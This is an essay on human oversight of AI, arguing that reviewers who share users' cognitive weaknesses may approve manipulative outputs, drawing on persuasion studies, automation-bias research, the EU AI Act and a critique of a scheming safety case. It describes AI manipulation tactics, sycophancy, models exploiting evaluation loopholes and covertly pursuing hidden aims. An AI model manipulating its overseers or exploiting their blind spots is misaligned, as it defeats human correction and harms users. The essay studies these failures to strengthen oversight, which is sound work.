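# Human oversight as a safeguard against AI manipulation when overseers share the weaknesses being exploited

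## What human oversight is and what it is asked to catch

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. People monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The authors consider oversight a failure if it makes harm neither less likely nor less severe, even when people carry it out carefully.

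Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI health adviser whether she may take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The adviser wrongly replies that a few days of ibuprofen is fine if she takes it with food. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and eating first does not remove that risk. But the reply is friendly and well organised, mentions a clinical guideline, and deals with the worry most people have about ibuprofen, which is an upset stomach. A reviewer who is not a pharmacist has a few minutes to mark the reply acceptable or unacceptable, and the same features that would reassure the patient can reassure the reviewer too.

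The reviewer is an overseer, meaning a person who rates, tests or reviews an AI system's outputs and whose verdict affects what the system does or becomes. The patient is not an overseer, because any doubt she has about the answer affects only her own decision. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 research seminar, likewise excludes patients who use mental health chatbots from oversight personnel.

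### Where human judgment enters

The earliest chance to catch the ibuprofen answer comes during training, long before the patient asks anything. The overseer at this stage is a rater, who compares the model's candidate answers to a prompt and decides which is better, usually with written instructions from the developer on what makes an answer good. That decision has large, indirect effects through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

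1. The developer gives the model a prompt and has it write two answers.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one. Many raters do this for many prompts.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the record of those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts it until the answers people picked tend to score above the answers they passed over.
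4. The developer has the original model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

No person needs to read the answers in step 4, because the reward model predicts which one a rater would prefer. An answer's accuracy affects its score only to the extent that raters could recognise it. Suppose raters who have never heard of the warfarin interaction keep choosing the warm, mistaken answer over a blunt "no, ask your pharmacist". The data do not include their reasons, so the reward model starts to give higher scores for whatever the winning answers had in common. Step 4 can then carry that preference into answers about other drugs, or about pensions.

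People also judge the finished model when the developer, or an outside group, tests it before release. A tester sees the model's replies to prompts the tester chose, often ones written to provoke bad behaviour, and summary scores over many such prompts. The tester then judges whether the model as a whole is safe enough to release, and on what conditions, and can have it sent back for more training, delay it, or ask for extra protections. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. The same report warns that reliable testing before release has become harder, since models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A tester could grade the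 adviser's replies to five hundred medication questions against a pharmacist's answers, and the score could still be a weaker guide to how the adviser treats patients than it appears.

Once the system is in use, the overseer sees its outputs on real cases, or the actions that an AI agent proposes to take. She can accept the output, correct it, override it or stop the system. Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan with this information. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses afterwards, while safety officers watch for drift, a gradual decline in the tool's performance as conditions change. The framework distinguishes these jobs by what they can change. Real-time oversight can correct one patient's report, while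 systemic oversight uses results from days or weeks and can lead to redesign or retraining. A compliance officer can also use patients' complaints to demand redesign or retraining.

The reviewer checking the warfarin reply can protect one patient, but only if the system holds the reply until she has made a decision. A rater who rejects the same reply helps shape how the model answers everyone, but doesn't protect any particular patient. The rater is also furthest from the consequences, because no patient will come back to report a nosebleed.

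### Four things that can look alike

The warfarin reply is wrong. What kind of wrong matters, because the remedies differ.

Persuasion, the broadest of the terms, means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by good or bad means. An adviser that talks the patient out of ibuprofen by explaining the bleeding risk has persuaded her, and a reviewer should want more persuasion of this kind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls it rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny.

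Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, so its success does not depend on the claim being true. Suppose the patient hesitates, and the adviser tells her that every cardiologist agrees with its advice and that by limping about she is letting down the grandchildren she looks after. Both tactics would work just as well if ibuprofen were poisonous. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark that sorts manipulative behaviour in longer conversations into 15 strategies, calls the first "authority faking", which borrows outside endorsement to put a position beyond challenge, and the second "emotional blackmail", which presses on guilt or duty.

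Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants to hear, even when that is wrong. The patient writes that she has always taken ibuprofen with her tablets and is sure it is fine, and the adviser agrees, as it would have if she had written that she was sure it was dangerous.

An AI adviser makes an honest error when it confuses warfarin with another drug, or repeats a mistake from its training text, and would give the same answer however the user phrased the question. "Honest" here describes how the answer affects the reader and doesn't imply that the adviser has a conscience. The answer states a false claim plainly, and anyone who checks the claim can reject it.

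A reviewer who reads a single transcript often cannot tell whether an answer such as "a few days is fine" is an error, sycophancy or one step in a manipulation. Asking the question again in different words helps distinguish sycophancy from error. Manipulation is harder to identify, partly because researchers disagree about what it requires. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* defines it as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasizes a hidden objective to which the user never consented. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping, and describes manipulation as often, though not always, covert.

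Intentions and hidden objectives are hard for an overseer to judge, because the overseer mostly sees text. The *CogManip* rule for "doubling down", where a model refuses to concede after a user has exposed its mistake, requires checking the model's private reasoning as well as its reply. A reviewer who sees only the reply can apply only part of the rule. It is also unclear what "deliberately" means for a model that acquired a habit because raters liked it. Defining manipulation by its mechanism avoids these problems, at least in principle, because the overseer asks instead whether the influence would have worked equally well on a false claim, though this is still hard to judge for someone the influence may be affecting.

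### Not knowing, and being misled

Reviewers might approve the warfarin reply for two different reasons. One reviewer has never heard of the interaction and has nothing to look it up in. She would probably reject the reply if she had a table of drug interactions or could phone a pharmacist. Another reviewer has the table open and sees the combination listed as a serious risk, but she approves the reply anyway because she is convinced by its smoothly worded claim that such warnings concern long-term use. A second table would not obviously help her, since the reply has already given her a reason to discount the first.

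Langer and colleagues hold that effective oversight depends on the overseer having epistemic access (a view of the relevant facts), causal power to change the outcome, self-control, and fitting intentions. The uninformed reviewer lacks epistemic access. The misled reviewer's failure is harder to classify, because she has the facts and the authority to reject, and she wants the patient to be safe. Self-control is closest to what she lacks, but she doesn't experience a lapse of control because she thinks she has weighed the evidence. Automation bias, the well-studied tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it, can lead to her mistake, and so can a manipulative reply.

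Both reviewers' errors look the same in the records. An organisation can measure its false approval rate, the share of wrong or manipulative outputs that its reviewers accept, if it has ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the reviewer and the model. The rate alone does not show which failure produced it. An organisation that assumes its reviewers lack knowledge will buy reference material and training, which makes sense for the uninformed reviewer but may do little for her colleague.

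### How far policy relies on overseers

Gaube and colleagues note that people in many fields increasingly treat human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the clearest legal expression of this view. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be built so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. The provider, the company that develops the system, either builds in the oversight measures or identifies measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

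As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For certain biometric identification systems, the article also requires confirmation by at least two people. The provider must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely automatically on the system's output, which the article calls automation bias.

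Statutes rarely name psychological biases, and automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming it. Article 14 calls for awareness of the bias but sets no separate test of whether aware reviewers accept fewer wrong outputs than unaware ones. It also does not mention manipulation of the overseer, though the Act covers some manipulative systems among its prohibited practices.

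Article 14 is also narrower than the everyday idea of oversight. In a talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that people can oversee AI through design decisions and later inspection, whereas the Act's oversight duty concerns the period of use. It therefore places no duty on the rater who compares two answers in training. It would apply to the reviewer of the warfarin reply only if the adviser counted as high-risk under the Act.

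These requirements are not yet binding, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. According to the Commission, the first group includes education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control, and the second includes products such as lifts and toys. The regulation's preamble cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will mostly be exempt unless their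 design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The comparable step in the United States is an accord that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed with the White House in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December they agreed that each company would have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

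An outside auditor may be less inclined than an employee to approve a product just because the company wants to ship it, but this independence does not by itself make the auditor harder to mislead. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to ensure that models do not get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. It is unclear from the quoted terms whether an auditor will also examine how a model influences the people who talk to it or check its answers.

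## The argument that the safeguard is circular

The warfarin reply illustrates a general argument against relying on a reviewer's approval. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some AI outputs move human judgment by means that do not track the truth.
2. The overseer judges with the same faculties as the people who receive the outputs, and she sees the same outputs.
3. Nothing independent of her judgment checks her verdict.
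4. Her approval is therefore weak evidence that an output did not manipulate anyone.

The second premise is that overseers have shared vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses of judgment that they have in common with the people who receive the outputs. The safeguard is circular because an organisation relies on an overseer's approval to show that an output is not manipulative, but that approval is reliable only if the output has not manipulated the overseer.

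The argument does not apply to a good deal of oversight. The same reviewer may be excellent at catching insults, broken links and recipes for explosives, because those faults do not impair her ability to notice them. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the similarly limited point that, in safety-critical design work, a record that a person accepted an output does not by itself establish that the output is correct.

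### How much an approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives "weak evidence" an exact meaning. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that an approved output is honest = odds before review × P(approve | honest) / P(approve | manipulative)

P(approve | honest) is the probability that the reviewer approves an honest output, where "honest" means any output that does not manipulate, even if it is mistaken. P(approve | manipulative) is her false approval rate for manipulative outputs. The ratio of the two determines how strongly her approval counts as evidence that an output is honest. Even if she approves nearly all honest outputs, we can't tell whether her approval is evidence of honesty without also knowing how often she approves manipulative ones.

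Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them manipulative, and reviewers approve 90% of the honest ones. The value of their approval depends on what share of the manipulative ones they also approve.

| False approval rate | Ratio | Honest outputs approved | Manipulative outputs approved | Manipulative share of approved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 810 | 90 | 10.0% |
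| 99% | 0.91 | 810 | 99 | 10.9% |

If reviewers approve 90% of honest outputs and 20% of manipulative ones, review cuts the manipulative share from 10% to 2.4%. If they approve 90% of both, review works no better than random selection. If they approve 99% of manipulative outputs, review slightly raises the manipulative share, because reviewers reject honest outputs more often. That could happen if manipulative outputs were more pleasant to read than honest ones, and training a model on raters' approval can produce such outputs.

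The organisation could hardly tell from its records which case it was in. Reviewers approve 83% of all outputs in the first case, 90% in the second and 90.9% in the third, and a manager without ground truth cannot tell from these totals whether her team is effective. Even a decent ratio may not be enough. If half the outputs were manipulative, 18% of those approved by reviewers with a ratio of 4.5 would still be manipulative.

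Some data for the formula exist, though they come from users, not overseers. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss a purchase or an emotional conflict with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with a manipulative adviser, against 12.8% with a neutral one. Yet 86.4% called the manipulative adviser helpful, almost the same as the 87.1% for the neutral one. In the financial scenarios, the helpfulness figures were 86.8% and 97.5%.

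If a "helpful" rating counted as approval, the ratios would be about 1.01 and 1.12. Review at those ratios would reduce the share of manipulative outputs from 10% to 9.9% or 9.0%. The adviser was influencing the people who gave these ratings, so the figures illustrate how weak approval can be as evidence, but they do not estimate how a trained reviewer would perform.

### Whether persuasion depends on being right

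In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content matched human-written content in some persuasion experiments. By June there was evidence that AI was clearly more persuasive. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them to prepare. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a debater or an AI system, and rated it again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. Debaters moved participants 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points.

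The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over a control conversation, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

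Other work shows that the ability is widespread. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe an earlier experiment with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect.

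None of this establishes the first premise, because a persuader could win by being better informed. Hackenburg and colleagues' data on accuracy are more telling. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unconstrained and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. These correlations cannot prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, but they do suggest how hard a reviewer's task is. At two minutes a claim, checking 37 claims would take her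 more than an hour.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this more directly by having the same model argue both sides. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued either for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that chance could explain. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to the researchers' fact-check. Participants also rated the misleading arguments higher than the debunking ones, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84, so a reviewer with the same preferences would have a ratio below 1.

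The same experiments show that truth still has some advantage. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for the misleading conversations. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. In another experiment, instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the misleading effect by about two thirds and left debunking roughly as strong as before. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

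The best evidence against alarm comes from a study of everyday chatbot use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot. For some of them, it was secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, this moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

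Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because it seldom happened. The chatbot raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the message. But people whose usage gave the chatbot more chances to raise it had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, and their views shifted no more than other people's, so passing mentions seem to be weak as well as rare. Users in the covert group also noticed something, because they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

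This result is reassuring about the public but applies only partly to overseers. A user can spend eight weeks planning holidays and never reach the persuasive passage, but a reviewer has to read it as part of her job. In this respect she is more like the participants in the single open conversation, whom the researchers paid to engage with the argument. In that conversation the chatbot always opposed the participant's existing view, so it argued for the policy with some people and against it with others. Both groups moved towards its position, by 0.22 and 0.42 standard deviations, so they cannot both have been moving towards the truth.

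The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This matters much less for oversight than for an election campaign, because a reviewer has to be persuaded only until she approves the output.

### The dispute over careful reasoning

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, put a broader version of the argument to researchers in 2018. They already knew that machine-learning systems fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, to cause a mistake, and on inputs that don't resemble their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human judgment to be free of these problems, since the mind is partly a set of learned, specialised modules that nobody designed with much foresight. He suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small,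 ill-defined region of possible inputs, and badly everywhere around it. If so, making an AI system defer to human judgment would not make it safe. Dai complained that several plans for safe AI relied on an unstated assumption that the humans involved were safe.

One researcher who replied thought the analogy was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai answered that an argument can be extremely persuasive but wrong, making it an adversarial example for explicit reasoning. He granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or one can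 overrule the other. He thought this protection was often good enough against other people but doubted it would hold against a much stronger optimiser.

Another researcher accepted that people behave badly on some inputs and disagreed mainly about priorities. The researcher argued that the remedies for this have little in common with those for security flaws in machine learning, and that people already working on getting AI systems to do what their users intend should continue. Another suggestion was that safety work could grow along with AI capabilities, which would leave this problem to later researchers.

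A more philosophical objection concerned values. A reviewer can be factually wrong about warfarin and ibuprofen, but if an AI system changes what someone wants, it is less obvious what she has got wrong, because her values were supposed to be the standard. Dai responded that people's reactions to situations far outside their experience may be close to random, and that it would be odd to treat those reactions as their real values. Defining manipulation by its mechanism also avoids part of this difficulty, since it does not require anyone to settle which values are correct.

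The 2026 experiments partly support both sides. Participants were free to reason explicitly, and many still moved towards falsehoods. But slowing the AI down and shortening its messages removed its lead over human experts. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. A reviewer whose employer gives her an afternoon might therefore do better than a participant with 14 minutes.

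### How an overseer differs from a target

The second premise may be too strong for reasons besides time. A reviewer with no grandchildren and no sore knee can read the adviser's appeal to the patient's guilt without being moved by it. This detachment protects better against personal appeals than against a long run of confident factual claims, which can impress anyone who does not know the subject.

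People also differ in what sways them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants in India responded differently from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reviewer in London therefore only partly shares the vulnerabilities of a patient in Delhi, which weakens the second premise. This does not necessarily make her a better overseer, because she may approve an appeal that has no effect on her but works very well on the patient. There is also a limit to how much people differ. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 subgroups that Hackenburg and colleagues examined.

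Experience also helps reviewers, since someone who reads hundreds of replies can notice that the adviser credits "every cardiologist" with opposite opinions on different days, which no single patient could see. But experience may teach a reviewer to look for the wrong things. In the public policy experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the researchers told some models to use tactics such as guilt and fear, and gave others only a covert goal. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the first group and 8.8% from the second, yet the two groups were about equally persuasive. Sabour and colleagues likewise found that giving an adviser established psychological strategies did not increase the rate of harmful choices beyond what the hidden aim alone produced. A reviewer who rejects replies by counting guilt trips would treat the two kinds of model very differently,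 despite their similar influence.

Tools may help more. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tests an interface that labels manipulative tactics during a conversation, highlights the wording and explains what hidden incentive it may serve. Among 488 people who took advice from an AI with a harmful hidden objective, those with the interface shifted 78% less towards that objective. This is strong evidence that shared vulnerabilities can be reduced. But every participant had a manipulative adviser, so the experiment covers only half of the Bayesian ratio and does not show how often the warnings would lead people to reject honest advice.

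Suspicion also matters, and an organisation can prompt it by telling reviewers what to look for. In *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, participants watched 20 videos of people saying they liked someone, half of whom were lying, and the researchers did not mention deception. Only 3.1% of viewers brought up lying when asked afterwards whether anything had seemed suspicious or unusual, but when asked directly, 63.4% said they had thought someone might be lying. The question itself probably prompted some of that suspicion, but overseers are also asked directly about deception.

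*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI models write, test and defend, takes a sensible middle position on the second premise. It treats independence as a relation between a particular person and a particular machine. A reviewer may start out independent, but she loses that independence as she reads the machine's output and adopts its assumptions, unless the organisation designs the work to protect it.

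### Whether outsiders detect what targets miss

The second premise would fail in practice if third parties reliably saw through influence that worked on its targets, even if both had the same faculties. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, compared how customers and observers judged salespeople. When the salesperson's ulterior motive was not obvious, customers who were mentally busy with the encounter judged the salesperson more sincere than observers with attention to spare did. When the motive was obvious, both groups took it into account. Observers therefore had an advantage when motives were hidden, which is when an overseer would most want one, but it depended on their having attention to spare. A rater with a long queue and a few minutes per reply may judge more like the busy customer.

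The evidence on AI is thinner. In a check on the experiment behind *The Hidden Puppet Master*, outside raters scored 17 conversations from 1 to 5 for pursuit of a hidden incentive. The manipulative conversations averaged 4.54 and the controls 1.42. Participants in the main experiment changed their beliefs by an average of 15.8 percentage points. Together, these results are weak evidence that outsiders see what targets miss, because the raters had been told what to score, the sample was tiny, and the average belief change covers shifts in either direction among all participants, including the controls. Targets might also recognise the influence and change their beliefs anyway.

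Reviewers can also detect a fault without objecting to it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbot conversations gave higher sycophancy scores to a chatbot designed to be sycophantic. They disliked its fawning, liked its excitement, and considered its uncritical agreement neither good nor bad, though that is probably the most dangerous of the three in a health adviser. A reviewer with the same reactions could describe the warfarin adviser's behaviour accurately and still approve it.

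Research on ordinary lying gives a rough idea of how well outsiders detect lies without special help. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* cites a meta-analysis that found accuracy of about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. If people were equally accurate on truths and lies, that would give a ratio of 1.17 and reduce a 10% share of lies to 8.6%. In one experiment, readers of interview transcripts reached about 70%, which on the same assumption would reduce the share to 4.5%. Interviewers also often improve as they ask more questions. *How private is private information?* points out that most lie-detection experiments allow no such interaction, so they may underrate an overseer who can question the system. The experiments may also overrate her, since the known cues to lying include pupil dilation and a high-pitched voice, which are absent from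 text.

Advice on what to look for can make people worse at detecting deception. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 79% of observers correctly believed a truthful interviewee, while 47% recognised a deceptive one. Among observers told to judge by how detailed the account was, only 23% recognised the deception. A guideline that rewards specific, detailed answers could similarly mislead someone reviewing a language model, which can easily produce detail.

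None of these experiments compares how working reviewers and the people the outputs target judge the same AI outputs, which would test the second premise directly. The existing evidence suggests that outsiders do have an advantage, but that it depends on time, attention and knowing that there may be something to find.

### An assumption in a published safety case

Such uncertainty matters when a developer's argument for safety depends on overseers. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. One premise is that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. By this reasoning,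 an AI system under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm, and the company's tests indicated that the model was not.

Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, object that this baseline is "asserted, not demonstrated". The safety case does not specify who the reviewers are, what they have authority to approve or how quickly they can intervene. It includes no formal threat modelling or case studies to show that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm. Barrett and colleagues also list ways oversight of an AI system can fail, including manipulation by the model's outputs. They cite one of DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

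Barrett and colleagues had little contact with the company and could not establish whether it had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model. They object that the argument depends on a particular level of performance from the overseers but includes no measurement of it. In Bayesian terms, the safety case relies on a favourable ratio of two probabilities without an estimate of either. They do not claim that the overseers failed.

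## How reviewers come to defer to the machine

Reviewers can fail even when what they read isn't designed to influence them. Suppose the health adviser has answered medication questions well for months. The reviewer used to look up every pair of drugs, but she found the adviser right nearly every time and now checks only the replies that seem odd to her. The warfarin reply doesn't seem odd, so she approves it because the earlier replies were good. She might have approved it even if it had been curt and badly written.

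### How trust replaces checking

Automation bias usually builds up gradually. The machine is right most of the time, and the reviewer learns this. Checking takes effort and seldom turns up an error, so she checks less. When the machine does make a mistake, she examines its output less closely than she would have on her first day.

Reviewers have a sensible reason to defer. If the adviser is wrong in 1 reply out of 100 and a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends nearly 17 hours checking for each error she could find. But if she stops checking, she approves wrong replies at the same rate as right ones, so her approval is no evidence that a reply is correct. Her record still looks excellent, because 99% of the replies she approves are correct.

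In 2010, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed the effect to limited attention. When several tasks compete, people take attention away from the one that a machine seems to be handling. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) draw on that work in *Stuck on Suggestions* and describe blind trust replacing a vigilant search for information. They note that the bias also appears in people who have only one task, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation. The difficulty of verifying the machine's output may also matter.

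Reviewers may scrutinize a machine less when it is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more reliable machine makes fewer errors, so fewer may get through in total, but reviewers can miss a larger share of the errors it does make.

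Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the machine doesn't flag a problem and the person misses it too. A pharmacist makes this error if her software fails to flag warfarin with ibuprofen and she dispenses both. In an error of commission, the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it, as the reviewer does when she accepts "a few days is fine".

### What happens when the machine is wrong

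The evidence on omission is limited, but the effect it shows is large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the figures do not estimate how often this happens in a clinic.

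The best-known figures on errors of commission also come from radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

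*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some cases the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there. The table shows how often readers in each experiment gave the right rating, and how often they still called the falsely marked scans unremarkable.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms: AI right | Mammograms: AI wrong | Brain scans: no AI | Brain scans: false AI mark |
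|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The mammography columns compare how readers did with right and wrong suggestions, but Dratsch and colleagues did not report how the same readers did with no suggestion. The drop therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The brain-scan experiment has an unaided baseline, but only 30 readings per group. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* and the mammography study both found that experience helps, but they differ on whether it can remove the effect entirely.

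A single general-purpose AI model answers questions about drugs, contracts and tax, so a reviewer with long experience in one of these fields is a novice in the others.

Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image samples, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after its faulty advice. This figure excludes mistakes the expert would have made anyway, which partly explains why it is so much lower than the mammography figures. Overall, the AI improved the experts' performance. Time pressure did not make the harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

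### Deference without persuasion

The mammogram readers saw a suggested category with no argument, flattery or appeal to guilt, and many still followed it. This kind of deference requires only that the reviewer believe the source is usually right. A persuaded reviewer, by contrast, has changed her mind about the claim itself. She could tell a colleague why short-term ibuprofen is supposedly safe, and might still believe it is safe after learning that the adviser was unreliable.

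An organisation could distinguish deference from persuasion by changing one thing at a time. If reviewers approve a bare "acceptable" from a trusted system as often as they approve its full explanation, the explanation has little effect on their decisions. If they approve the explanation just as often when they don't know where it came from, the machine's reputation matters little. The remedies differ because accurate information about how often the system fails should help a reviewer who defers, but does not directly answer the argument that a persuaded reviewer has accepted.

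Deference may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. This suggests that people defer to AI systems out of an ordinary habit of taking advice when they are unsure, which patients and reviewers are both likely to have.

Deference does not require manipulation, so even an entirely honest system can produce it. Deference would also help a system with harmful aims, which would not need to be persuasive, since a long run of good answers would lower reviewers' scrutiny of the one answer that served those aims.

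### Checking an answer after seeing it

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers question the model or look things up. This is a basic form of scalable oversight, meaning methods intended to let a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. In an encouraging early result from 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

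Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign of this on factual exam questions. People whose final answer was right had sent the model an average of 4.52 messages, compared with 5.60 for those whose final answer was wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who sent none. The same pattern appeared in data from a replication with a stronger model.

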